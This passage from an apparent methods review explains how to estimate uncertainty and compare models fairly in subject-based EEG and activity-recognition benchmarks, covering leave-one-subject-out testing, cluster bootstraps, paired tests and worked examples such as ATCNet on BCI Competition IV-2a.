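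O'Connell and Speiser argue that LOSO's reputation for high variance is mostly undeserved. The reputation comes from the overlap between training sets. With nine people, any two of the networks share seven of their eight training people. But for metrics that average over individual observations, the overlap adds about the same total variance whatever the number of folds, and leave-one-out has no split noise because there is only one way to split the data. They also find that, for a fixed number of training runs, using more folds is usually better than repeating the cross-validation.

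Their simulations used a simple smoothing model and 250 to 1,000 observations, conditions very different from those of a neural network trained on eight people. Varoquaux got a different result with another simple classifier in *Cross-validation failure* (2017). With 100 observations, leave-one-out errors reached about 10.3 points in either direction, compared with 8.1 for fifty random splits. The two schemes did equally well when he replaced the trained classifier with a fixed rule, so the difference came from training.

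LOSO is still a sensible default for a small dataset because it tests each subject once and leaves the most subjects for training. On larger datasets, leave-N-subjects-out is usually preferable because nested tuning then takes less computation than with LOSO.

### When each person has one diagnosis

On APAVA, the Alzheimer's dataset, Jeon and colleagues tested every model on the same four people. The dataset has 23 people, so there are 8,855 possible groups of four.

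Suppose a model diagnoses all four test subjects correctly. A model whose true accuracy is $p$ does this with probability $p^4$, which is 2.5% when $p$ is about 0.40. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 40% to 100%, and a model worse than guessing could have produced the perfect score. Nine correct out of nine would raise the lower end to 66%, and 23 out of 23 would raise it to 85%.

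Cutting the recordings into more windows doesn't make up for having few subjects. Jeon and colleagues' version of APAVA has 663 windows, while Wang and colleagues obtained 9,282 from the same 23 people, partly by resampling the recordings at several rates.

LOSO can push a model's score below chance when each person has one label. Suppose a dataset has ten patients and ten healthy people, and a model learns nothing and always gives the more common label in its training data. When the researcher holds out a patient, nine patients and ten healthy people remain, so the model answers "healthy" and is wrong. It is wrong about every healthy person for the same reason, so it scores 0%, where guessing would give 50%. Holding out one patient and one healthy person together prevents this.

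Holding out pairs also makes it possible to calculate the AUC, which compares patients with healthy people and so can't be calculated for a single test person. Ordinary cross-validation compares only people in the same fold. *Leave-pair-out* cross-validation compares every patient with every healthy person, using a network trained on neither, but with ten of each it takes 100 training runs. More folds are not always better for the AUC, because each fold then contains fewer pairs. In O'Connell and Speiser's simulation, five folds gave lower variance than ten.

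The precision of an AUC depends heavily on the size of the smaller class. In *Validating the Validation*, Robinson, Glen and Lee (2019) reanalysed models that predict whether chemical compounds are biologically active. One test fold had 35 compounds, only three of them inactive. A network's AUC on it was 0.44, with a 95% interval from 0.035 to 0.94. Yet the average over three such folds was 0.57 with a standard error of 0.05, which makes the result look much more precise than it is.

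### How many independent windows a dataset is worth

In activity recognition and many BCI tasks, each person has windows from every class. These windows tell the researcher more than a single diagnosis would, but less than the same number of windows from different people. For $n$ people with $m$ windows each, the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

The denominator, called the *design effect*, is the factor by which the correlation increases the variance. Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the model being right about one window and about another from the same person. If $\rho = 0$, the effective sample size is the number of windows. If $\rho = 1$, the model gets either all or none of a person's windows right, so the effective sample size is the number of people.

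One session of BCI Competition IV-2a contains 288 trials from each of nine people, or 2,592 in total. If $\rho = 0.1$, the design effect is 1 + 287 × 0.1 = 29.7, so the trials are equivalent to about 87 independent ones. For a model with 70% accuracy, the standard error is 4.9 points, whereas treating the trials as independent would give 0.9.

Even a correlation of 0.1 means that, at 70% accuracy, people's accuracies have a standard deviation of about 14 points. The same trials would be worth about 670 independent trials with $\rho = 0.01$ and about 18 with $\rho = 0.5$. In diagnosis, $\rho$ can be close to 1 because a network often gives nearly all of a person's windows the same label.

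Recording more trials from the same people soon stops helping, because the effective sample size can never exceed $n/\rho$, which is 90 here. Ten times as many trials per person would raise it only from 87 to just under 90. Doubling the number of people would raise it to 175.

Hong, Lim and Bae (2026), in *Beyond Point Estimates*, used UCI-HAR to measure how correlation within each person's data affects the standard error of a score. They trained a small random forest on data from two people and tested it on data from 25 others, obtaining a macro-F1 of 0.774. The standard error was 0.004 when they treated the windows as independent and 0.020 when they allowed for correlation between windows from the same person, which makes the variance about 25 times larger.

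This changed the conclusion of the team's test of whether the model's true macro-F1 was above a benchmark of 0.755. The p-value was below 0.001 when windows were treated as independent, but 0.181 when people were the unit, so the test by person gave no good reason to think the model was above the benchmark.

Hong and colleagues also simulated 50 to 200 people with 100 to 300 observations each. When all of a person's observations were equally correlated, 95% intervals that ignored the correlation often contained the true value only 20% to 40% of the time. When the correlation faded between distant observations, these intervals contained it roughly 70% to 90% of the time. Real recordings probably have both kinds of correlation, because neighbouring windows resemble each other and some people are harder to classify throughout.

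### Why the spread between folds is misleading

Many papers calculate an error bar from the spread of scores across folds. Varoquaux's paper is the classic warning against this and against small samples in general. Suppose a classifier with a true accuracy of 75% labels 100 independent observations. In about 90% of such experiments, its score will fall between 68% and 82%, within 7 points of the true accuracy. When Varoquaux compared cross-validated scores on brain-imaging data with scores on large held-out sets, the errors extended at least 10 points either way.

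Scores based on a few dozen people can be unstable. In a public contest to diagnose schizophrenia from brain scans, the organisers scored each entry on 30 people and again on 28 others, and the two scores differed by up to about 15 points in either direction.

Varoquaux then simulated data for which he could measure the true accuracy, and compared the actual errors with the error bars that the usual formula computes from the folds. All figures are plus or minus percentage points.

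| Observations | Leave-one-out: actual error | Leave-one-out: error bar from folds | 50 random splits: actual error | 50 random splits: error bar from folds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 18.9 | 13.8 | 15.3 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 10.3 | 7.4 | 8.1 | 2.0 |
| 300 | 5.9 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 0.6 |

The error bars from the random splits are about a quarter of the right size. Each split held out 20% of the data, so the fifty splits tested each observation about ten times, but the formula treats the fifty scores as independent. More splits would shrink the error bars further without adding any data. The simulated observations were independent, so for a diagnosis dataset the first column corresponds to the number of people.

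Large errors also make selection leakage worse. Varoquaux took one person's brain scans and swapped the labels in every other session, so that no method should have beaten 50%. He then tried almost 50 standard combinations of classifier, feature selection and smoothing. With all 12 sessions, the scores ranged from 44% to 52%. The best score was 57% with six sessions and 71% with four.

A better formula can't fully solve the problem with the folds, because they share training data. Bengio and Grandvalet proved in 2004 that no estimator of the variance of K-fold cross-validation is unbiased (right on average) for every kind of data. Suppose that one of nine people has a faulty sensor, which makes every network trained on that person's data 3 points worse. In LOSO, eight of the nine networks train on that person's data, so nearly all the scores fall together. The average drops by almost 3 points,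 but the spread between the scores hardly changes. With only this dataset, a researcher can't tell whether the faulty sensor lowered the scores or the method is 3 points worse. To measure how much the average varies in this way, they would need several datasets with different people.

Useful intervals are still possible under extra assumptions. *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error* (Bayle, Janson and colleagues, 2020) derives intervals that are correct for large samples if the training method is stable, which roughly means that replacing one training example has little effect on the result. The intervals apply to leave-one-out and to other numbers of folds. O'Connell and Speiser point out that these intervals are for the average performance of the particular networks trained in that run, and leave out the variation from training on other people, which can make the true variance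 larger or smaller. In one of their simulations, training accounted for 45% of the main part of the variance.

Other methods account for this variation by retraining on resampled data, which can take thousands of runs. *Constructing Confidence Intervals for 'the' Generalization Error* (2024) compared many methods experimentally because so few have formal guarantees. None of this work fully covers a LOSO experiment with correlated windows. O'Connell and Speiser assume independent observations, and Hong and colleagues assume a single trained model. Reducing each person's windows to one score makes the independence assumption reasonable but leaves a sample of only nine people.

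### What different seeds can and can't show

Papers often report a score with a "±" from several runs. What this number means depends on what the researcher changed between runs.

| What changes between runs | What the spread measures |
|---|---|
| Hardware or software version | Differences in rounding and in the order of calculations |
| Seed, with the same split | Luck in training, for these training and test people |
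| Assignment of the same people to folds | Split noise, plus luck in training if the seed also changes |
| The people themselves | How much the result would vary in a new study |

Randomness in training can change a model's score substantially. In *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, Coakley and Gundersen (2026) ran 186 experiments on image classification and time-series forecasting, each with 100 seeds and fixed data. The scores often did not follow a bell curve. The forecasting models had nearly three times as many unusually bad runs as the image models, and a good average did not guarantee consistent results. Most studies use three to ten seeds, which can easily miss the bad runs.

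Coakley and Gundersen also review earlier measurements. In one study, random choices in training changed accuracy by up to 10.8%. Hardware and software alone changed overall accuracy by up to 2.9%, and accuracy for a single class by up to 52.4%. In another study, changing one weight by the smallest amount the computer can represent produced a substantially different network.

Running more seeds reduces this variation but not the variation between people. Suppose a researcher tests a network on nine people whose scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, and that changing the seed moves the average score with a standard deviation of 2 points. With $S$ seeds, the standard error for new people is

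$$\sqrt{\frac{15^2}{9} + \frac{2^2}{S}}$$

This is 5.4 points with one seed, 5.0 with ten and still 5.0 with a hundred. A paper that reported the standard error across ten seeds would give ±0.6, which measures the uncertainty in the average score on these nine people but not the uncertainty in how the model would score on a tenth person.

In an extreme example, Jeon and colleagues probed a pretrained model using a procedure with no randomness, so every seed gave the same score on APAVA. Because the spread was zero, they reported these results without an error bar, although the score depended on four people.

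By contrast, EEGNet trained from scratch on the same split had an AUC of 0.723 on the four test people, with a standard deviation of 0.197 over five seeds. With so few test people, a different prediction for just one of them can change the score substantially, so a single run is almost uninformative.

The same paper shows why a "±" needs an explanation. Jeon and colleagues kept the same test subjects for every seed on APAVA and BCI Competition IV-2a. On several other datasets, each seed also drew new test subjects, so the spread included some of the variation between subjects. They describe this difference, but a reader who saw only the numbers could not tell what each spread included.

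Repeated cross-validation is similarly limited, because the spread between repetitions measures only the variation from how the data are split and any randomness in training. LOSO has only one possible split, so repeating it with the same seeds gives the same result, apart from small numerical differences.

### One score per person

The following procedure gives an interval for new people at almost no extra cost:

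1. Test each person exactly once per seed, using LOSO or leave-N-subjects-out, and use several seeds if possible.
2. Average each person's scores over the seeds, so that each person has one score.
3. Publish all of these scores in a table or plot.
4. Draw people at random with replacement until there are as many as in the dataset, and average their scores. Some people will appear twice and others not at all.
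5. Repeat step 4 about 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the averages is the interval.

Steps 4 and 5 are called a *cluster bootstrap*. The researcher must resample people rather than windows, because resampling windows would again treat those from the same person as independent. The same rule applies in other fields. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of language models, had 670 answers to 52 prompts but no longer had the individual judgments needed for a bootstrap. It therefore calculated the interval as if there were only 52 observations.

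For example, suppose nine people have accuracies of 48, 55, 61, 66, 70, 74, 79, 86 and 91%. The average is 70%, with a bootstrap interval of about 61% to 79%. The individual accuracies are just as informative, since they show that the model is barely usable for some people and very good for others.

For a diagnosis, the score in step 2 can be whether the model diagnosed the person correctly, for instance by a majority vote over that person's windows, as Wang and colleagues do. Macro-F1 is harder to calculate for each person because some people may not have performed every activity. The researcher can keep a table of right and wrong labels for each person, add up the tables of the people drawn in step 4, and calculate macro-F1 from the total. This gives people with more windows more weight, so researchers should report how they calculated macro-F1.

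The resampling has to come after testing. If the researcher resampled people before running LOSO, someone drawn twice could be in both the training and the test data, causing identity leakage.

With fewer than about ten people, the bootstrap interval is too narrow because it treats them as if they were the whole population and ignores the error in estimating the spread from so few scores. The usual alternative is the *t interval*, which allows for this error and runs from 59% to 81% in the example above. The table compares the two intervals, assuming people's scores follow a normal distribution. The figures are approximate, especially for four people.

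| People | Width of the bootstrap interval compared with the t interval | How often a "95%" bootstrap interval contains the true average |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 81% |
| 9 | 80% | 90% |
| 23 | 92% | 93% |

The bootstrap fails when everyone has the same score. If a model diagnoses four people out of four correctly, every resample also scores 100%, so the interval has no width. The t interval has no width either. The binomial calculation gives a more realistic interval of 40% to 100%.

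All of these intervals are computed with the trained networks held fixed, so they leave out how much the scores would change if the networks were trained on different people. They also apply to the model's future users only if those users resemble the people in the dataset, which is doubtful for a group like PAMAP2's.

Researchers should resample the largest groups whose members share something important. Hong and colleagues recommend treating a patient as one unit even if that patient made several visits. By the same logic, a researcher who wants to know how well a model will do at new hospitals should resample hospitals. If all the patients came from two hospitals, the researcher has only two independent observations, too few for any method to calculate a useful interval.

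## Comparing two models on the same subjects

Most papers on these datasets introduce a new model and claim that it beats older ones. Comparing two models on the same people can be more precise than measuring either model's accuracy alone. Some people's data are hard for every model to classify, and subtracting one model's score from the other's for each person removes much of that variation. This only works if the researcher trains and tests both models in the same way. Copying the older model's score from its paper saves time, but that score usually comes from a different procedure.

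### One dataset name, several experiments

Papers from 2025 and 2026 use the recordings of BCI Competition IV-2a, with two sessions per person, for quite different tests:

- **Same person, next session.** The network trains on a person's first session and labels that person's second session, as in the original competition. Altaheri, Karray and Karimi (2025), in *Temporal convolutional transformer for EEG based motor imagery decoding*, ran ten models this way.
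- **Leave-one-subject-out.** Altaheri and colleagues also trained on the first sessions of eight people and tested on the second session of the ninth. Basit and colleagues used only the first session, for both training and testing.
- **Subjects 8 and 9 as the test group.** Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LEAF*, trained on the other seven people. *NeurIPT* (2025) trains on subjects 1 to 5 and uses 6 and 7 for validation.
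- **Two movements only.** Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MIRepNet*, kept the left-hand and right-hand trials, trained on 30% of one session from each person and tested on the rest.

EEGNet appears in most of these papers, so its scores show how much the procedure matters.

| Training data | Test data | EEGNet | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person's first session | The same person's second session | 69–81% | 25% |
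| Subjects 1–7 | Subjects 8 and 9 | 63.7% | 25% |
| First session of eight people | Second session of the ninth | 52.0% | 25% |
| First session of seven people, with an eighth for validation | First session of the ninth | 40.3% | 25% |
| 30% of one person's session, two movements | The rest of that session | 62.4% | 50% |

Subjects 8 and 9 may also be an easy pair. In one published table of networks trained on each person's own data, EEGNet scored 85.8% and 86.5% on these two, compared with an average of 80.6% over all nine. Testing on only two people also provides few trials, at most 1,152 here. Jiang and colleagues list their model, LEAF, as the best on this dataset with a balanced accuracy of 63.8%, compared with 63.7% for EEGNet, a difference of fewer than two trials.

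Papers on wearable sensors have the same problem. Burzer and colleagues found that three network designs had published scores on the activity dataset PAMAP2 with windows of 1.28, 4 and 5.12 seconds. The longest window contains four times as much movement data as the shortest. Some differences are harder to notice. In HARTH, another activity dataset, one of the 22 recordings has 100 readings a second, although the dataset's description says 50. Teams that correct this are using different data from teams that don't.

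Even papers that train on the first session and test on the second can differ by several points. Chen and Chen (2026), in *Global Response Normalization in a Convolutional Transformer Network for Cross-Session Motor Imagery*, trained CTNet, a published network, in three ways:

| Use of the 288 first-session trials | Accuracy on the second session |
|---|---|
| 204 for training, 84 for validation | 76.5% |
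| Retrain on all 288, for the number of epochs chosen in the first row | 79.3% |
| Draw new validation trials in every epoch | 81.7% |

In the third procedure, a validation trial in one epoch could be a training trial in the next. The median validation accuracy was therefore 100%, and the rule for choosing an epoch typically picked one near the end of the run. The five-point range across the three procedures comes from differences in how much data the network trained on, how the researchers augmented it, and which epoch they kept. It is not due to leakage from the test data, because none of the procedures used the second session to make choices.

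### Published scores and reruns of ATCNet

ATCNet is a popular network for classifying imagined movement. It combines convolutions with attention, which gives more weight to the most informative parts of a recording. Altaheri, Muhammad and Alsulaiman, who designed it, reported an accuracy of about 85.4% on IV-2a after training on each person's first session and testing on the second.

In the *EEG-ATCNet* code repository, the developers now warn that the script that follows the method in their papers is "not aligned with best practice", and they direct users to a newer script with separate training, validation and test data. They don't say what was wrong with the old method. Selection leakage is a plausible explanation, because adding validation data would fix a procedure that chose the final network by its test score.

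The table compares published scores with reruns. All the scores come from training on each person's first session and testing on the second. The first row is from *ATCNet-CIAM for Multi-Session Motor Imagery EEG Signal Classification* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). Its scores are probably copied from earlier papers, since the ATCNet average matches the published one.

| Source | How the researchers chose the final network | ATCNet | EEGNet |
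|---|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues | Probably as in earlier papers | 85.4% | 80.6% |
| Altaheri and colleagues | Last epoch, with no selection | 83.4–83.8% | 70.4–72.6% |
| *EEG-ATCNet*, newer script | Separate validation data | 81.1% | 68.7% |
| *Matched-Input Estimates Differ in Sign Across Architectures* | Validation data from the first session | 57.9–65.6% | – |

Selection leakage is unlikely to explain all of these gaps. ATCNet loses about four points with the newer script, while EEGNet loses twelve. If choosing on the test session were the only cause, it would have to help EEGNet about three times as much as ATCNet. The newer script probably trains EEGNet less well. It also gives DeepConvNet only 42.8% on IV-2a, although the same network reaches 87.5% on a dataset of real movements. ATCNet's designers also changed its settings to reduce overfitting.

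The study with the lowest ATCNet scores used the strictest rules, but it adjusted only two settings of the network's design and trained on about 230 trials per person. Because it tuned the model so lightly, its results don't show that a leak produced the 20-point gap between its scores and the higher ones.

### A worked comparison

ATCNet-CIAM is a modified ATCNet with extra attention modules. Le and colleagues report an average accuracy of 86.3% for it and list 85.4% for ATCNet. They also publish each person's score, so readers can check the 0.9-point lead.

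| Subject | ATCNet-CIAM | ATCNet | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.8 | 88.5 | +1.3 |
| 2 | 80.9 | 70.5 | +10.4 |
| 3 | 96.2 | 97.6 | −1.4 |
| 4 | 79.7 | 81.0 | −1.3 |
| 5 | 83.9 | 83.0 | +0.9 |
| 6 | 75.0 | 73.6 | +1.4 |
| 7 | 91.8 | 93.1 | −1.3 |
| 8 | 91.0 | 90.3 | +0.7 |
| 9 | 88.7 | 91.0 | −2.3 |
| Mean | 86.3 | 85.4 | +0.9 |

The new model is better for five people and worse for four. The two models are within 2.3 points of each other for everyone except subject 2. Each person's test session has 288 trials, so a difference of 1.3 points is about four trials.

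The nine differences have a mean of 0.93 and a standard deviation of 3.81. The 95% interval for the mean difference is

$$0.93 \pm 2.31 \times \frac{3.81}{\sqrt{9}}$$

or −2.0 to 3.9 points, where 2.31 is the value from the t distribution for nine people. The data are compatible with ATCNet being 2 points better and with the new model being almost 4 points better.

With paired scores, the standard error of the difference is 1.3 points, but it would be 3.8 if the researcher treated the two columns as scores from unrelated groups of people.

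Without subject 2, the mean difference is −0.25 points, slightly in favour of ATCNet. Le and colleagues take the improvement on subject 2 as a sign that their model copes better with noisy signals. That could be true, since all four older models in their table scored between 66% and 71% on subject 2, but testing it would require more people with similarly poor signals. Dropping subject 2 would be wrong, because nothing suggests that the recording is invalid.

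These calculations are based on the published numbers. If the ATCNet column comes from an earlier paper, the differences also include the effects of any changes in windowing, augmentation and training, which a researcher can't separate from the effect of the new modules.

### Three tests for paired scores

A *paired t-test* divides the mean difference by its standard error, which here gives 0.93/1.27 = 0.74 and a p-value of about 0.48. If the two models were equally good on average, a mean difference at least this large would occur about half the time. The test assumes that the differences are roughly normally distributed, which is doubtful given subject 2's extreme value.

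The *Wilcoxon signed-rank test* ranks the differences by size, ignoring their sign, and adds up the ranks separately for the subjects on whom each model did better. Subject 2 gets the top rank of 9, whether the difference is 3 points or 30. In this example both sums are 22.5, so the p-value is 1.

A *sign-flip test* uses the size of each person's difference between the two models. If neither model has an advantage, each difference was equally likely to have had the opposite sign. Nine people give 2⁹ = 512 combinations of signs, and in 360 of them the mean is at least as far from zero as the observed mean of 0.93. The p-value is 360/512, or 0.70.

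With so few people, the Wilcoxon and sign-flip tests can't produce a very small p-value. The most extreme result is that one model wins for everyone, and only two of the $2^n$ combinations of signs are that extreme. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore

$$\frac{2}{2^n} = 2^{1-n}$$

| People | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 0.031 |
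| 9 | 0.0039 |
| 14 | 0.00012 |

With fewer than six people, neither test can give a p-value below 0.05, no matter how much better one model is. This rules out a significant result on Opportunity, which has four people, or on subjects 8 and 9 of IV-2a. Counting windows instead of people would give a tiny p-value, but only because it treats each person's windows as independent.

The t-test has no such limit because it assumes the differences are normally distributed. If the difference between the two models happens to be nearly the same for each of four people, the test can return a p-value below 0.01. Four differences are too few to check the normality assumption, so that result deserves little trust.

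A bootstrap interval from resampling people can also make a small lead look more certain than it is. Chen and Chen tested whether adding a normalisation step improves CTNet. When they scored only trials without recording artefacts, the modified network led by 0.34 points, with an interval of 0.04 to 0.62. The interval excludes zero, but the sign-flip test gave a p-value of 0.0625. Bootstrap intervals from nine people tend to be too narrow, as they do for a single model's score.

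A low p-value does not show why two models perform differently. ATCNet-CIAM outperforms the EEGNet results reported in the same paper on every subject, which gives a Wilcoxon p-value of 0.0039, the lowest possible with nine subjects. The difference could still come from a different training procedure.

### When the folds share training data

In the worked example, each network trains on only one person's recordings, so the nine differences are close to independent. But in leave-one-subject-out cross-validation, one person's data can shift the differences in nearly every fold, as in the earlier faulty-sensor example. The spread between folds is then too small, and the ordinary t-test produces too many significant results.

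In 2003, Nadeau and Bengio proposed a correction that makes the standard error larger:

$$t = \frac{\bar d}{s_d\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{J} + \dfrac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}}}$$

Here $\bar d$ is the mean difference, $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences across folds, and $J$ is the number of folds times the number of repetitions. When the researcher splits by person, $n_{\text{test}}$ and $n_{\text{train}}$ are the numbers of people in the test and training sets. The ordinary t-test has only $1/J$ under the square root.

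The extra term comes from a simple model of the overlap. If the differences from any two folds have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of their mean is, on average, $s_d^2$ times

$$\frac{1}{J} + \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$$

Nadeau and Bengio set $\rho$ equal to the share of the data in the test part, which turns the second term into $n_{\text{test}}/n_{\text{train}}$.

Suppose a researcher compares two models on 50 people using ten-fold cross-validation, with 45 people for training and 5 for testing in each fold. The new model scores 2.0 points higher on average, and the standard deviation of this difference across folds is 2.5 points.

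| | Ordinary t-test | Corrected t-test |
|---|---|---|
| Term under the square root | 1/10 = 0.100 | 1/10 + 5/45 = 0.211 |
| Standard error | 0.79 points | 1.15 points |
| t | 2.53 | 1.74 |
| p-value (9 degrees of freedom) | about 0.03 | about 0.12 |

If the spread stayed the same, repeating the ten-fold procedure ten times with different groups would reduce the ordinary standard error to 0.25 points without adding any subjects. The corrected standard error would be 0.87 points. More repetitions could not reduce it below 0.83, because the 5/45 term stays the same.

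For leave-one-subject-out cross-validation with nine people, the correction multiplies the standard error by 1.46. If the differences in the ATCNet example had come from such an experiment, the interval would have been about −3.3 to 5.2 points.

The correction is a rule of thumb derived for repeated random splits, and the true correlation depends on the model and the data. Using the correction is still better than assuming the correlation is zero.

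### Correcting for several comparisons

Comparing a model with many others will probably produce a significant difference by chance. Altaheri and colleagues compared their new model, TCFormer, with nine others on IV-2a. They ran 34 t-tests at a threshold of 0.05, covering results with and without augmentation and for both known and new people. If all the models were equally good, we would still expect one or two of these tests to be significant.

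*Holm's method* limits the chance of even one false positive. The researcher multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first result above 0.05. The less strict *Benjamini–Hochberg method* limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results.

Most of TCFormer's significant leads have p-values below 0.01, and some, such as its lead over EEGNet, exceed ten points. These leads are unlikely to be due to chance. Its 3.3-point lead over ATCNet on new people, with augmentation, is less certain because the p-value is reported only as below 0.05. On known people, the tests found no significant difference between the two models.

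Correcting for multiple comparisons can make a result from a small dataset lose statistical significance. With nine people, a Wilcoxon p-value of 0.0039 stays below 0.05 after Holm's correction if it is the only strong result among 12 comparisons (0.047), but not among 13 (0.051). With six people, even two comparisons are too many if only one result reaches the smallest possible p-value. It is better to name one main comparison before seeing any test scores and to treat the others as exploratory.

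### When a test finds no difference

A p-value above 0.05 doesn't show that two models are equally good. In the ATCNet example, the differences vary so much between people that a nine-person study has an 80% chance of detecting a true lead only if that lead is at least about 4 points. Detecting a true 1-point lead with the same reliability would take about 115 people.

The interval shows how much a study can rule out. Chen and Chen found that the normalisation step changed the score by a mean of 0.25 points, with an interval of −0.06 to 0.56 and a p-value of 0.191. Like the ATCNet comparison, this result is not significant, but it is far more informative because the interval makes a gain of even one point implausible. The two networks differ by only 32 adjustable weights and were trained with the same starting weights, batch order and augmented trials, so much of the random variation in training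 was the same for both and cancelled out when their scores were subtracted.

To claim that two models are equivalent, a researcher should decide in advance how small a difference would not matter, for example one point in either direction. The data support the claim if the whole 90% interval lies within that range. The 90% interval for ATCNet-CIAM runs from −1.4 to 3.3, so the data do not support a claim of equivalence.

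Nine people can be enough to compare two models when the difference is large and consistent. *Matched-Input Estimates Differ in Sign Across Architectures* reports that fine-tuning the pretrained CBraMod model on IV-2a gave an accuracy 13 to 14 points higher than training the same network from random weights. In each of three repeats with new seeds and new validation data, the pretrained network was more accurate for at least eight of the nine people.

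Inconclusive results are still worth publishing. *BrainPilot* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that designed a new network for IV-2a and compared it with EEGNet. The new network scored higher, but the difference was reported as nonsignificant (p = 0.107 in a t-test and 0.129 in a Wilcoxon test).

### How many claimed improvements have good evidence

*False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) examined 347 papers from a leading 2023 conference on medical imaging. Of these, 126 were about classifying images and 221 were about *segmentation*, or outlining structures such as organs or tumours. More than 80% of the papers claimed to outperform earlier methods, but only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers tested whether the improvement was statistically significant.

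The team then estimated the probability that the top-ranked method in each paper was not really better than the second.

| | Classification | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of test images | 500 | 62 |
| Papers with more than a 5% probability of a false claim | 86% | 53% |
| Papers with more than a 30% probability | 58% | 25% |

The median lead in classification was 0.01, or about five images in a test set of 500. The team estimated that confirming such a lead would take at least 4,000 images. Segmentation papers did better with fewer images because each image provides many pixels to score, whereas a classification is either right or wrong.

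Christodoulou and colleagues did not rerun any of the models, so they can't say how many of the claims are false. They also had to assume how often two models are right about the same images, using values from other datasets. A small lead is less likely to be due to chance when the models agree more often. Their conclusion held when they varied this assumption. No one seems to have done an equivalent count for wearable sensors or EEG, where test sets often have far fewer people and the windows are correlated.

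### Rerunning the older model fairly

A fair comparison needs new runs of both models:

1. Use the same people, windows, folds and score for both. Train both with the same set of seeds and average each person's scores over them.
2. Give both models the same amount of tuning, with the same validation people.
3. Check the older model's new score against its published one under the original procedure, and investigate a large gap before going on.
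4. Include a simple method as a third competitor.
5. Publish the difference for each person, with an interval for the mean.

Equal tuning means trying a similar number of settings for each model, not using identical settings, because a learning rate that suits one network may be bad for another. Altaheri and colleagues increased the number of filters in CTNet, a competing model, from 8 to 20. According to their code page, *TCFormer*, this raised CTNet's accuracy on known people from 79.2% to 81.9%. This gain of 2.7 points from one setting is larger than TCFormer's lead over ATCNet.

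The same team compared versions of TCFormer by their test accuracy, which ranged from 83.0% to 84.8%. TCFormer's final score may therefore contain some selection leakage that ATCNet's does not, even though the team always kept the network from the last epoch.

Both models should also be trained with the same augmentation. The paper's text reports that TCFormer leads ATCNet by 1.39 points, but this compares TCFormer trained with augmentation to ATCNet trained without it. TCFormer leads by 1.0 point when both use augmentation, and ATCNet leads by 0.3 when neither does. The paper's significance tests compare the models under the same augmentation setting.

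A single network's accuracy should not be compared with that of several networks whose predictions are averaged. Chen and Chen averaged the predictions of five CTNet networks trained with different seeds, and accuracy rose from 76.5% to 81.4%. A paper that used averaging only for its own model could report a gain of about five points without improving the design.

Giving both models the same input can favour one of them. *Matched-Input Estimates Differ in Sign Across Architectures* trained three networks on two versions of the IV-2a signals, one limited to 8–30 Hz and the other covering 0.1–75 Hz.

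| Input | ATCNet | ShallowConvNet | EEG Conformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–30 Hz | 57.9% | 64.5% | 61.8% |
| 0.1–75 Hz | 65.6% | 60.8% | 53.1% |

ATCNet ranks last with the narrow range and first with the wide one. None of the three changes was significant after correction, so the reversal may be partly luck. If the models need different inputs, the researcher can run each model on both versions and use the validation data to choose a version for each.

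When a new model adds a module to an old one, a control can show whether the idea behind the module matters. Chen and Chen's normalisation step adapts to each trial, so they also tested a version with the same number of extra weights that applies the same adjustment to every trial. The two versions differed by only 0.12 points.

A simple baseline can change the meaning of a result. Jeon and colleagues' band-power classifier beat several EEG foundation models, as described earlier. Liu and colleagues included common spatial patterns with linear discriminant analysis, a classical method that finds combinations of electrodes whose signal strength differs most between two movements, then separates the movements with a straight boundary. With about 43 training trials per person, it averaged 72.1% on the two-movement version of IV-2a, while EEGNet averaged 62.4%. A new network could therefore beat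 EEGNet by nine points in this test and still be worse than the classical method. The classical method beat EEGNet for seven of the nine people, with a mean lead of 9.7 points and a 95% interval of about 0.9 to 18.4.

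## Comparing models across many datasets

A model that clearly outperforms another on one dataset can lose that advantage on the next, even when the tasks look alike. In *Matched-Input Estimates Differ in Sign Across Architectures*, three networks trained from scratch each beat the pretrained CBraMod model for all nine people in BCI Competition IV-2a, the most significant result a Wilcoxon test can give with nine people. The study also used BNCI2014-004, which has nine people imagining movements too, but with two movements instead of four and three electrodes instead of 22. On that dataset, CBraMod's accuracy was 80.9%, between EEG Conformer's 79.8% and ShallowConvNet's 81.9%.

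A paired test on one dataset supports a conclusion about more people recorded in the same way. It can't show whether the result holds for other sensors, tasks or laboratories, because these don't vary within the dataset. Researchers need many datasets to find out whether a model is better in general. They can't rely on published scores for this comparison, because research groups prepare the data and train the models differently. A shared benchmark removes these differences by running every model on every dataset with the same code.

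### Nineteen methods on 29 activity datasets

For the HARENA benchmark, Burzer and colleagues started with 81 candidate datasets and kept 29. Their criteria included free access, more than one identified subject, and at least 30 citations, though they waived the citation minimum for important new releases. None of the criteria depended on how well any network performed. The datasets have 4 to 94 subjects, 2 to 33 activities and 3 to 133 sensor channels.

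The team compared 16 networks published between 2015 and 2026 with three classical methods: random forests, k-nearest neighbours and support vector machines. The classical methods used a few simple statistics of each channel.

They cut the recordings into half-overlapping windows of two or three seconds and divided the people in each dataset into at most ten groups, each of which served once as the test group. For datasets with up to ten people, this is the same as leave-one-subject-out (LOSO) testing. Grouping people in the larger datasets reduced the number of training runs from 25,688 to 10,564, and every training set still included at least 86% of the people in its dataset.

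All the networks had the same training recipe, with a learning rate of 0.001, batches of 64 windows and at most 100 epochs. They kept the default internal settings from the original code. The table shows some of the results for three-second windows, averaged over the 29 datasets.

| Method | Year | Adjustable weights | Mean macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-HAR | 2015 | 217,000 | 74.4% |
| Triple-Cross-Attn | 2022 | 767,000 | 74.0% |
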